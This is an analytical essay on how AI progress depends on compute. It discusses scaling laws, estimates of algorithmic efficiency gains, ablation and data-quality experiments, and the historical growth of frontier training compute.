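loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer divides compute between N and D in the best way, the exponent for compute is (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives an irreducible loss of 1.69, but that figure is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. A reanalysis of the paper's data gave 1.8, and Gundlach and colleagues list other studies with values from 1.68 to 2.01. The values differ partly because irreducible loss depends on the text used.

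Despite these corrections, the laws have predicted the results of much larger training runs. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code by fitting a curve with an irreducible part to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter a great deal

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on a fact or a step of reasoning. If training lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1 and changes nothing else, the average falls by only 0.02, but the model's probability of producing the right token there rises from 5% to 37%.

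Long tasks magnify small improvements because one mistake can spoil the result. If a task has 100 steps and each succeeds independently 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the same effect can make steady progress on each step look like a sudden jump in the score for the whole task.

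Ruoss and colleagues trained some chess networks to copy Stockfish's preferred move and others to predict its evaluation of every move. The networks that predicted evaluations chose Stockfish's preferred move 63.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for those trained to copy it. On puzzles, where a network had to find the entire sequence of moves, they succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 65.7%. The puzzles used different positions from the single-move test, so the longer sequences may not fully explain why the gap was wider on puzzles.

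Scores also stop being informative when a test becomes too easy. In the same study, two settings of Stockfish solved 99.8% and 100% of the puzzles, but their tournament ratings differed by 224 points. Scores on a typical benchmark therefore improve little while models fail nearly every question, rise rapidly as models begin to succeed, and level off near the maximum, even though the loss can fall smoothly throughout.

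### Are the returns poor?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and existential risk, argued in January 2025 that scaling laws show extremely poor returns on compute. He defined accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. With an exponent of 0.050, accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists seldom consider a method practical if the resources it needs grow with a power anywhere near that high. Ord drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's graph of compute and loss, where lowering the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute.

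He also argued that better algorithms do not solve the problem. If new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, they shrink the constant in front of the exponential but leave the exponent the same, so the algorithm still scales badly.

The first part of this argument is weaker if we count only the loss that a model could remove. If the irreducible loss in OpenAI's data was about 1.9, as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, then the fall from 6 to 3 lowered the reducible loss from 4.1 to 1.1, and the million-fold increase in compute removed nearly three quarters of it. Any curve that includes irreducible loss also bends away from a pure power law as it approaches that limit, even if the model continues to learn at the same rate, so the bend in the 2022 study's curve, which Ord counted against scaling, does not by itself show that learning slowed.

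Gundlach and colleagues have evidence against the claim about algorithms because they measured different exponents for Transformers and an older kind of network.

Ord gave reasons why developers might accept such poor returns. When the scaling laws appeared, training runs could still grow a lot, because even the largest were far smaller than a big company could afford. Revenue might also rise much faster than accuracy. A developer who pays ten times as much for a 19% cut in reducible loss still gains if the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost, which can't be predicted from the exponent for loss. Ord noted that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With k between 0.093 and 0.154, each increase would cut the reducible loss by a third to a half. Users noticed a large improvement both times, though the methods changed as well.

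Ord is right that each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the one before, and none of these replies changes that. They concern how much a reduction is worth. If its value grows slowly, the compute required is a good reason to expect developers to stop, but the scaling laws do not measure that value.

### What fixed-method experiments can support

Scaling experiments let researchers change compute while keeping the method and the source of data the same. They therefore support claims about the shape of the relationship between compute and performance much better than the historical chess record does, because software improvements can't be mistaken for the effect of faster hardware. The relationship Kaplan and colleagues found in language models held over eight tenfold increases in compute. The shape still depends on the measure used. Each time compute is multiplied by the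 same factor, Elo rises by a fixed amount in Hex, while reducible loss falls by a fixed percentage in language models.

Researchers can't determine compute's share of progress from an experiment with one method, because it has no change in method to compare with the change in compute. They need separate scaling curves for old and new methods.

These experiments give the sufficiency claim limited support. The same method produces lower loss with more compute, but only if the training data also grow, and more chips do not supply that data. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model trained on a billion tokens has a loss of at least 1.69 + 1.24 = 2.93, however many parameters it has. A trillion tokens would lower that limit to 1.87.

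These experiments cannot test whether AI progress requires exponentially growing compute, because they hold the method fixed, which leaves only compute and data to increase. Outside the experiment, researchers with a fixed budget could look for a better method. One example is the corrected balance between model size and data, which developers could apply without more compute, although finding it had taken many training runs.

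### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024, developers have also put large amounts of compute into two later stages. In reinforcement learning, a trained language model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. At inference, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's chart for o1, an early reasoning model, shows its accuracy on a mathematics competition for high-school students rising in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of compute in both stages. This fits the shape claim, since each equal gain in accuracy took roughly the same multiplication of compute, though the pattern cannot continue past the test's maximum score.

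Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the compute used for the initial training on text. Gundlach and colleagues, who report the estimate, add that reasoning models cost substantially more to run. The gain therefore comes partly from using more compute to run the model in place of compute to train it, as in Hex.

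A rough calculation shows when writing longer answers takes less compute than training a larger model. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a developer who uses ten times the training compute gets a model about three times larger, which needs about three times as much calculation for each token it writes. Suppose a reasoning model of the original size reaches the same level by writing ten times as many tokens. Ignoring the compute used for its reinforcement learning, the reasoning model uses less compute overall if the original model, writing answers of the usual length, would use less than about 1.3 times its training compute over its lifetime. A popular model may exceed that threshold, in which case the larger model would use less compute overall.

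Researchers have not agreed on a formula for either stage. The 2026 experiments on single-player tasks found that Elo rose with the logarithm of compute in reinforcement learning. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, expects similar regularities after pretraining but acknowledges the lack of consensus on their exact form. There is much less evidence on these stages than on pretraining, where researchers have compared many runs of the same method over a wide range of compute.

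### Scaling on a fixed budget

Lu mainly examines how developers can keep improving models when each further gain requires more compute than the last. He distinguishes *logical compute*, the work that a standard version of the model would require, from the energy and time a developer needs to carry it out. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient software deliver more logical compute from the same energy. Lu argues that scaling can continue only if this efficiency keeps doubling.

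His model has a developer who spends the same physical resources every year. If efficiency doubles β times a year, and the first unit of compute is one year's worth at the starting efficiency, then after t years

reducible loss left = [1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β × ln 2)]^(−k).

Without efficiency gains, compute accumulates at a constant rate, and the expression in brackets becomes 1 + t. The table gives the results after ten years for an exponent of 0.063, from Lu's example, and for one of 0.154, from Hoffmann and colleagues.

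| Growth in efficiency | Reducible loss left, k = 0.063 | Reducible loss left, k = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| Doubling every two years | 75% | 50% |
| Doubling every 16 months | 69% | 41% |

The exponent matters as much as efficiency. After ten years, a developer with the higher exponent and no efficiency gains does as well as one with the lower exponent whose efficiency doubles every 16 months. The difference between them then grows. With steady doublings, the time needed to halve the reducible loss eventually settles at 1/(kβ) years, which is 13 years for k = 0.154 and a doubling every two years. Without doublings, the total elapsed time must grow about 90-fold for each halving.

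This supports Lu's claim of necessity, the word "requires", only under two conditions. If the exponent is fixed and the physical budget stops growing, progress along the curve nearly stops unless efficiency improves. But a larger budget can substitute for efficiency, and a method with a better exponent would change the calculation.

The evidence for such doublings also mixes gains in efficiency with reductions in the amount of computation needed. Lu cites a fall of more than 280-fold in two years in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, equal to about four doublings a year. Part of such a fall can come from smaller models that need fewer operations, rather than from a lower price per operation. His figure of 16 months comes from a study of image recognition from 2012 to 2019, which measured how many fewer operations newer methods needed to match AlexNet. By Lu's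 own definition, that is a reduction in the logical compute required for a given result, so it counts as progress in algorithms, not in how efficiently machines run them.

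## Estimates and ablations: how much language models owe to better algorithms

Researchers can measure the compute-equivalent gain of better neural networks, as Hippke did for chess programs. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, did this for image recognition by rebuilding well-known networks and comparing how much training compute each needed to match AlexNet. Gundlach and colleagues report that the requirement fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Lu's doubling time of 16 months comes from Hernandez and Brown's study.

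By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and estimated progress is faster for harder ones. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given accuracy halved. It halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months for 88%, close to the record at the time. The last figure would mean a 250,000-fold reduction in compute in one year, which is hard to believe.

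### The improvement that compute does not explain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted one formula to many language models instead of choosing a target. They counted as algorithmic progress any improvement that growth in model size and data did not explain. Economists estimate technical progress in much the same way, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output.

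They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. They then let better methods make each parameter and each token worth more every year:

loss = E + A / (N × p^t)^α + B / (D × q^t)^β.

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the factors by which the efficiency of parameters and data grows each year. If p were 1.5 and q were 2, a model built a year later could reach the same loss with two-thirds of the parameters and half the tokens. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the later model would need a third of the compute, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

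To fit the formula, Ho and colleagues needed each model's size, training data, publication date and loss on a common test. They collected over 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and had all four for 231. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged them by how well they predicted the loss of models held out of the fit. Their preferred version reached an R² of about 0.91 on these held-out models.

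The headline estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. The 90% confidence interval is 2 to 22 months, or a yearly gain of 1.5 to 64 times.

The paper's best-known figure is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, although Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012–2023, the span of the data. The figure comes from compounding a halving time of 7.5 months over nine years. A halving time of eight months would give a gain of about 12,000-fold, so rounding 7.5 up to eight nearly halves the total.

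Ho and colleagues concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms. They estimated that physical compute had grown about a million-fold since 2014, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth. They give its share as slightly under two-thirds, which better fits the 17-million-fold growth in physical compute shown in their chart. They also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This avoids the problem with Stockfish, where the first upgrade got most of the credit. By this measure too, compute contributed more than algorithms, whose contribution had shrunk over time.

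These results support the share claim, but the leftover includes better training data and any mistakes in the formula, as well as better algorithms. The most doubtful assumption, which Ho and colleagues warned about themselves, is that a new method saves the same fraction of compute on a small model as on a large one. They did not observe a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, anywhere in their data, and they found no convincing evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model match a huge one. They also tried versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time. These predicted almost as well as the preferred version, so the data could barely distinguish a fixed saving from one that grows with scale.

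### Why later estimates are higher

Most later estimates are higher than three times a year. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, collects several of them in a post for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One set comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined many tests to place models on a single scale of capability. Another comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also made an estimate for their forecast of time horizons.

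| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10 | 2–400 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simple regression | 20 | 7–40 |
| Scher | 20 | 2–200 |

(The ranges are of different kinds. Scher's is an 80% interval around his overall judgement, and the median of his measurements was 16.)

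Over five years, a gain of 3 times a year compounds to 243-fold and a gain of 20 times a year to 3.2 million-fold.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper measured loss on ordinary text and covered only pretraining. The later estimates use benchmark scores, which reflect some of the improvement from later stages of training. Developers publish too little about the compute used in those stages for anyone to separate that improvement out. Developers also choose training data with the tested skills in mind, which can raise a benchmark score without reducing the loss on encyclopedia articles by much.

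Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of performance falls after a model first reaches it. The usual method is to draw a line through the models that reached that level with progressively less compute. Each line has only a few points, so chance can greatly affect its slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and took roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 244 million times (5^12) in a year. Epoch AI gives this as an example of a result to discard, but less obvious flukes remain in the data.

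Catching up is also easier than going first. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, in a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, excluding the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation saves compute for developers who are catching up, but the developer of the best model has no better model to copy.

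Epoch AI derives a more moderate gain of 2 to 5 times a year from simpler comparisons between models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho's own best guess, which includes later stages of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from 2026, raises a different accounting problem. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that improvements of this kind were worth about 4 times a year. The post's author calculated that this would come to 16,000-fold over seven years, found that incredible, and suspected that some of the gain counted compute twice. (Amodei was describing the current rate, which may have been lower before.)

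Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. When the company buys many more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the chips run at 40% until engineers bring them back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as efficient as it was after the purchase. But an estimate of the company's compute based on its number of chips and the usual 60% already includes that gain, so multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice.

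### When better methods and more data go to different groups

Parker Whitfill raised a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The formula treats everyone who trains a model in a given year as equally skilled, so its estimates are biased if the quality of a group's methods is correlated with how much data or compute it uses. This problem is related to the two rising trends in the chess data, but it would remain even if every model came from the same year.

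In a hypothetical example, one group has excellent methods and little data, while another has ordinary methods and ten times as much data. Their models reach nearly the same loss. A researcher who assumes that their methods are equally good will conclude that using ten times as much data barely lowers the loss.

That mistake inflates algorithmic progress, because the formula expresses better methods as an equivalent amount of extra data. If ten times the data appears to cut the loss by 9%, new methods that cut it by 9% in a year count as a tenfold gain. If ten times the data really cuts the loss by 56%, the same methods count as only a 1.3-fold gain.

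These percentages correspond to exponents of 0.04 and 0.36. Whitfill compared an estimate of about 0.04 from historical models with experiments that keep the method fixed and so cannot have this bias. His first rough estimate was that the historical approach overstates the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. If that applied to the whole 2024 result, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, a gain of only 12% a year.

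The bias can also run the other way. If the groups with the most data also have the best methods, the regression attributes to data some of what the methods achieved, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. This may be truer of today's largest companies than of the academic groups behind many of the older models. Historical data alone cannot show which bias is larger, so the obvious way to find out is to run experiments.

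### Taking a modern model apart

Ho gives another reason to doubt that researchers keep finding large efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the gains directly through ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component of a system, or put back its older version, and measure how much worse the system becomes. The team used a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a low standard, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%.

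| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A simpler way of rescaling them | 1.09 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of representing word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

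Sanderson and colleagues had run similar tests in 2025 and also found modest gains. They estimated 1.7 for rotary encoding, compared with 1.44 here, and another group had found 1.1 to 1.3. The value of a component evidently depends on the rest of the model. Gundlach and colleagues also expect the value of rotary encoding to depend on the length of the text.

Gains measured one at a time also do not multiply. The largest change the team studied was the move to the Transformer from the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. If the separate gains, including this one, multiplied, a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the team measured 7.9 times. The team compares measuring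 gains separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than a complete Model T, because the other parts do not suit the engine, so the test would overstate how much better modern engines are.

The team used published estimates for improvements that were too hard to test on models this small. Mixture-of-experts designs, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, contribute a factor of about 2, better data about 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens about 1.6. Multiplying all of these by 7.9 gives 76. If the 2024 estimate of 22,000 is right, a factor of about 290 remains unexplained.

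### A gain that grows with compute

The team argues that the missing gain appears only in large models. To test this, they compared the scaling curves of their modern Transformers, which had up to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters. Reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformers and only 0.067 for the LSTMs. An early Transformer, made by reverting four components to older versions, had an exponent of 0.089.

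Two curves with different exponents move apart as compute grows. If a Transformer uses C units of compute, the LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(k_T/k_L) to match it, where k_T and k_L are the two exponents. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore

gain = constant × C^(k_T/k_L − 1).

The early Transformer's advantage grows with compute raised to the power 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The next table shows what the fitted curves imply.

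| Compute used by the early Transformer | Compute an LSTM would need, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 14 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 62 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 280 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1,300 |

Only the first row is near the range of the experiments. Sanderson and colleagues, who had suggested that the Transformer's benefit might depend on scale, estimated its advantage at 20 to 50 times at about 10^19 FLOP. The curves give about 40 times if 10^19 FLOP is the LSTM's compute, which is within that range, but about 130 times if it is the Transformer's.

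The other changes the team scaled up had little effect on the rate of improvement. Models trained with the older rule for adjusting parameters improved nearly as fast as those trained with the newer one, and the exponents of the early and modern Transformers are close. But if the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real and persists, it would be worth almost a factor of two after six tenfold increases in compute.

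A second scale-dependent change was the corrected balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its benefit from the rules published by Kaplan and colleagues and later by Hoffmann and colleagues, without training any models. Switching from the earlier rule to the later one would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the earlier rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

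The team then estimated the total gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level their trend for notable models reaches in 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers sized by the earlier rule contributes a factor of 352, the corrected balance 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in ten years. A developer with a small budget would therefore have gained far less from that decade's algorithms than a large company did.

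On a logarithmic scale, the million-fold growth in physical compute accounts for 63% of the combined growth, and the 3,360-fold gain accounts for the rest. If we also credit compute with both scale-dependent changes, its share rises to 96%. That figure overstates compute's share, because the Transformer already had an advantage in small models. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from how we assign credit, as it did with chess programs that needed fast machines.

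### Fast progress against one baseline and none against another

When a method's advantage grows with compute, measured progress can continue after discoveries stop. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute, which grows 4.1-fold annually. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of the developer's models rises 63% a year. The measured rate of progress is zero if the baseline is a Transformer that uses all its parameters for every token, because the developer's models have the same twofold advantage over it every year.

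The table assumes that the first model is 100 times as efficient as an LSTM.

| Year | Compute used | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 433 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. The first shows how much worse off the developer would be without the Transformer, and that loss grows. The second shows how much the developer gains from the mixture-of-experts design, and that gain stays at twofold because the developer adds no new method after year 0. A forecaster who treats the 63% as a rate of discovery and adds it to the growth of compute will expect the gains to continue if compute stops growing, but in this example they would end immediately.

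The 2024 estimate may include some of this effect. For this reason, the forum post calls the estimate's eight-month halving time mostly "a weird artifact of their methodology", though its author based that judgement on Gundlach and colleagues' analysis and said he was no expert. Excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance, the post puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

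### How reliable the extrapolation is

The total of 3,360 depends on extrapolating curves from about 10^17 FLOP to more than 10^22. Over that range, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the total. When the team kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP and made the difference between the Transformer's and LSTM's exponents a quarter smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, so the conclusion about their share is more certain than the total itself.

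The total has also changed between versions of the paper. Epoch AI's post describes an earlier version, which gave a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP and so seemed to account for all of the 2024 estimate. The revised curves would give only about 7,000-fold at that scale. The two studies now differ by a factor of 6.5 at 2023's level of compute. Data, smaller innovations or errors in either estimate might explain the gap.

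The LSTM side of the comparison is less certain, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because that worked better than two at every size they tested, but a large LSTM might need a different design. If better settings made LSTMs scale faster, the Transformer's advantage would shrink. Similarly, researchers long considered the older rule for adjusting parameters much worse for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

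The experiments also count only operations, so the 3,360 figure leaves out improvements that don't reduce their number. A change that keeps a large training run from failing can be essential even if it saves no compute, and a program that uses the chips' memory better can finish sooner with the same number of operations.

### Did growing compute shape the algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, which would support the necessity claim. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that algorithms have favoured large scale and give an extreme model of what that could mean:

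capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because the computer is too small for the better algorithms to help. Raising T to 100 as well lifts capability to 10,000. In this model, progress stops soon after compute does, however good the research is.

The same authors suggest another reading of the history. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed amount of compute, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might instead have searched for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Christiano made a similar point about chess, noting that few people still write programs for slow machines.

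If this reply is right, the ablation results understate what research could achieve on fixed compute, because they measure small-scale gains from work that was mostly aimed at larger scales. But the reply does not show that good small-scale methods exist. Cunningham and colleagues say the MIT experiments prove "conclusively" that the standard model, in which algorithms and compute simply multiply, is wrong. That seems too strong given how small the tested models were, but the experiments do make it unsafe to assume that gains at one scale carry over to another.

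### The contribution of data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect improvements in data. Such improvements are also hard to measure by loss, because the loss on a dataset depends on how predictable its text is. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used test scores instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They then trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

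At the largest scale, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection came from a much larger crawl of the web, and its makers had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

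Multiplied together, the two gains would be 44-fold, but a model with both improvements gained only about 15-fold (1.57 times a year over six years). That shortfall is about as large as the one in the MIT ablations. Patel and Han describe the effects of data and recipe as mostly independent because the sum of the two effects accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores, but that independence evidently does not mean that the savings in compute multiply.

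A 12-fold gain from data also conflicts with the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier work. Most of the older web collections in that work differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of 3 at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, although that work claimed a 10-fold gain for its own new collection. The value of careful selection may therefore shrink as models grow. Patel and Han think this is likely, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Data would then differ from the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, and the ratio of 12 to 3.7 would be a poor guide to the largest models. Patel and Han also argue that better designs mattered mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, which no experiment at a fixed small scale can measure.

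These experiments do show how much progress was possible without larger training runs. At a fixed small scale, better data and recipes together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat points to a similar rate. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas he puts GPT-2's cost in 2019 at about $43,000. The forum post attributes a factor of 6 of this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware. That leaves about 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9 times a year, for better software and data. The post's guess is that data contributed the largest part of this.

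These rates are well below the usual estimate of three times a year, but they are far from zero. Researchers would not have achieved the same rates if compute had stopped growing in 2019, because much of the work behind them used larger computers than the final training run did. Better data also has limits. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Developers can have models write new text, but the experiments did not test how well that works, and producing that text takes compute that the usual estimates leave out.

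## Observation: what happened at the frontier as compute growth changed

The growth of AI compute has changed pace more than once. If progress depends on exponential growth in compute, capabilities should have improved more slowly whenever compute grew more slowly. The record of released models allows a rough test of this, though nobody has deliberately held compute constant to see what would happen.

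### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x per year from 2010 to May 2024. For models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, growth was 5.3x per year over the whole period and about 4.2x per year after 2018. Epoch recommends summarizing the trend as 4x to 5x per year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a February 2026 update from Epoch that puts growth for frontier language models at 5x per year since 2020.

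These rates are much lower than the roughly 11.5 times a year that OpenAI reported in 2018, equivalent to a doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch excludes from its preferred frontier trend along with the related AlphaGo Master, because most of their compute went into simulating games and the two alone distort the trend. Even without them, Epoch found that growth slowed in about 2018. It tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the machines available, so they could grow quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, after which developers had to build large dedicated clusters.

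The lower rate fits later models well. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. At 4 to 5 times a year, the largest model would have used between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25, and that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, used 5 × 10^25. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

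Public information about training compute is much sparser after 2025. The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 do not disclose how much they used, and there are no public estimates comparable to those for GPT-4. Researchers can therefore measure the capability of the most recent models but can only guess at the compute used to train them.

### The 2022 forecast of a slowdown

Lohn and Musser (2022) predicted in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the trend OpenAI had found would break within two to three years, if it had not broken already. They expected this because training was becoming too expensive, there were too few chips, and very large models were hard to spread across many processors.

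The cost estimate used the price of renting Google's chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. By the end of 2021, the trend called for a model trained with just over a million petaflop/s-days of compute, which would have cost more than $450 million. The projection then extended the trend at constant prices.

| Date | Cost of training the largest model | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility |
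| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | One year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than the US economy produces in a year | – |

If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would double about every 4 months instead of every 3.4. That would move the last date only from June 2026 to May 2027.

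The chip supply led to a similar conclusion. Lohn and Musser generously estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. On the old trend, a single model would have needed all of those chips for three years by the end of 2025. More recent figures support their arithmetic. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 count equal to 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. The old trend would have reached roughly 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP by then, which would have taken all of that hardware about three years at full speed.

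Their third reason also described a real obstacle. By 2021 the largest models no longer fitted on one processor, so developers had to split them across several, which spent time waiting for one another's results. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model, occupied 280 chips. Training GPT-4.5 later posed the same problem on a larger scale. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several. OpenAI still achieved the tenfold increase.

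Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not continue. GPT-4's training used about 230,000 petaflop/s-days, less than a quarter of what the trend projected for 15 months before its release and about one-eightieth of what it projected for the release date. But their forecast was about compute growing by a factor of 11.5 a year, and training compute kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, which is roughly 40% slower on a logarithmic scale.

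Lohn and Musser also expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and on specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which needed only 16 of Google's chips for a few weeks. They were comparing AlphaFold with GPT-3, so their account is compatible with Thompson's, which attributed AlphaFold's success to having 1,000 times the compute of academic groups. Lohn and Musser doubted that better algorithms could fully make up for slower growth in compute, because compute had grown far faster than algorithmic efficiency since AlexNet.

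Language models improved enormously after the slowdown, which seems to count against the necessity claim. But no single measure of capability covers the years both before and after the slowdown. AlexNet classified images, AlphaGo Zero played Go and GPT-4 wrote text. The record therefore can't rule out that progress would have been faster still if compute had kept growing at the old rate.

### A better model from less training compute

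GPT-5 provided a more direct test in 2025. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to keep up that pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

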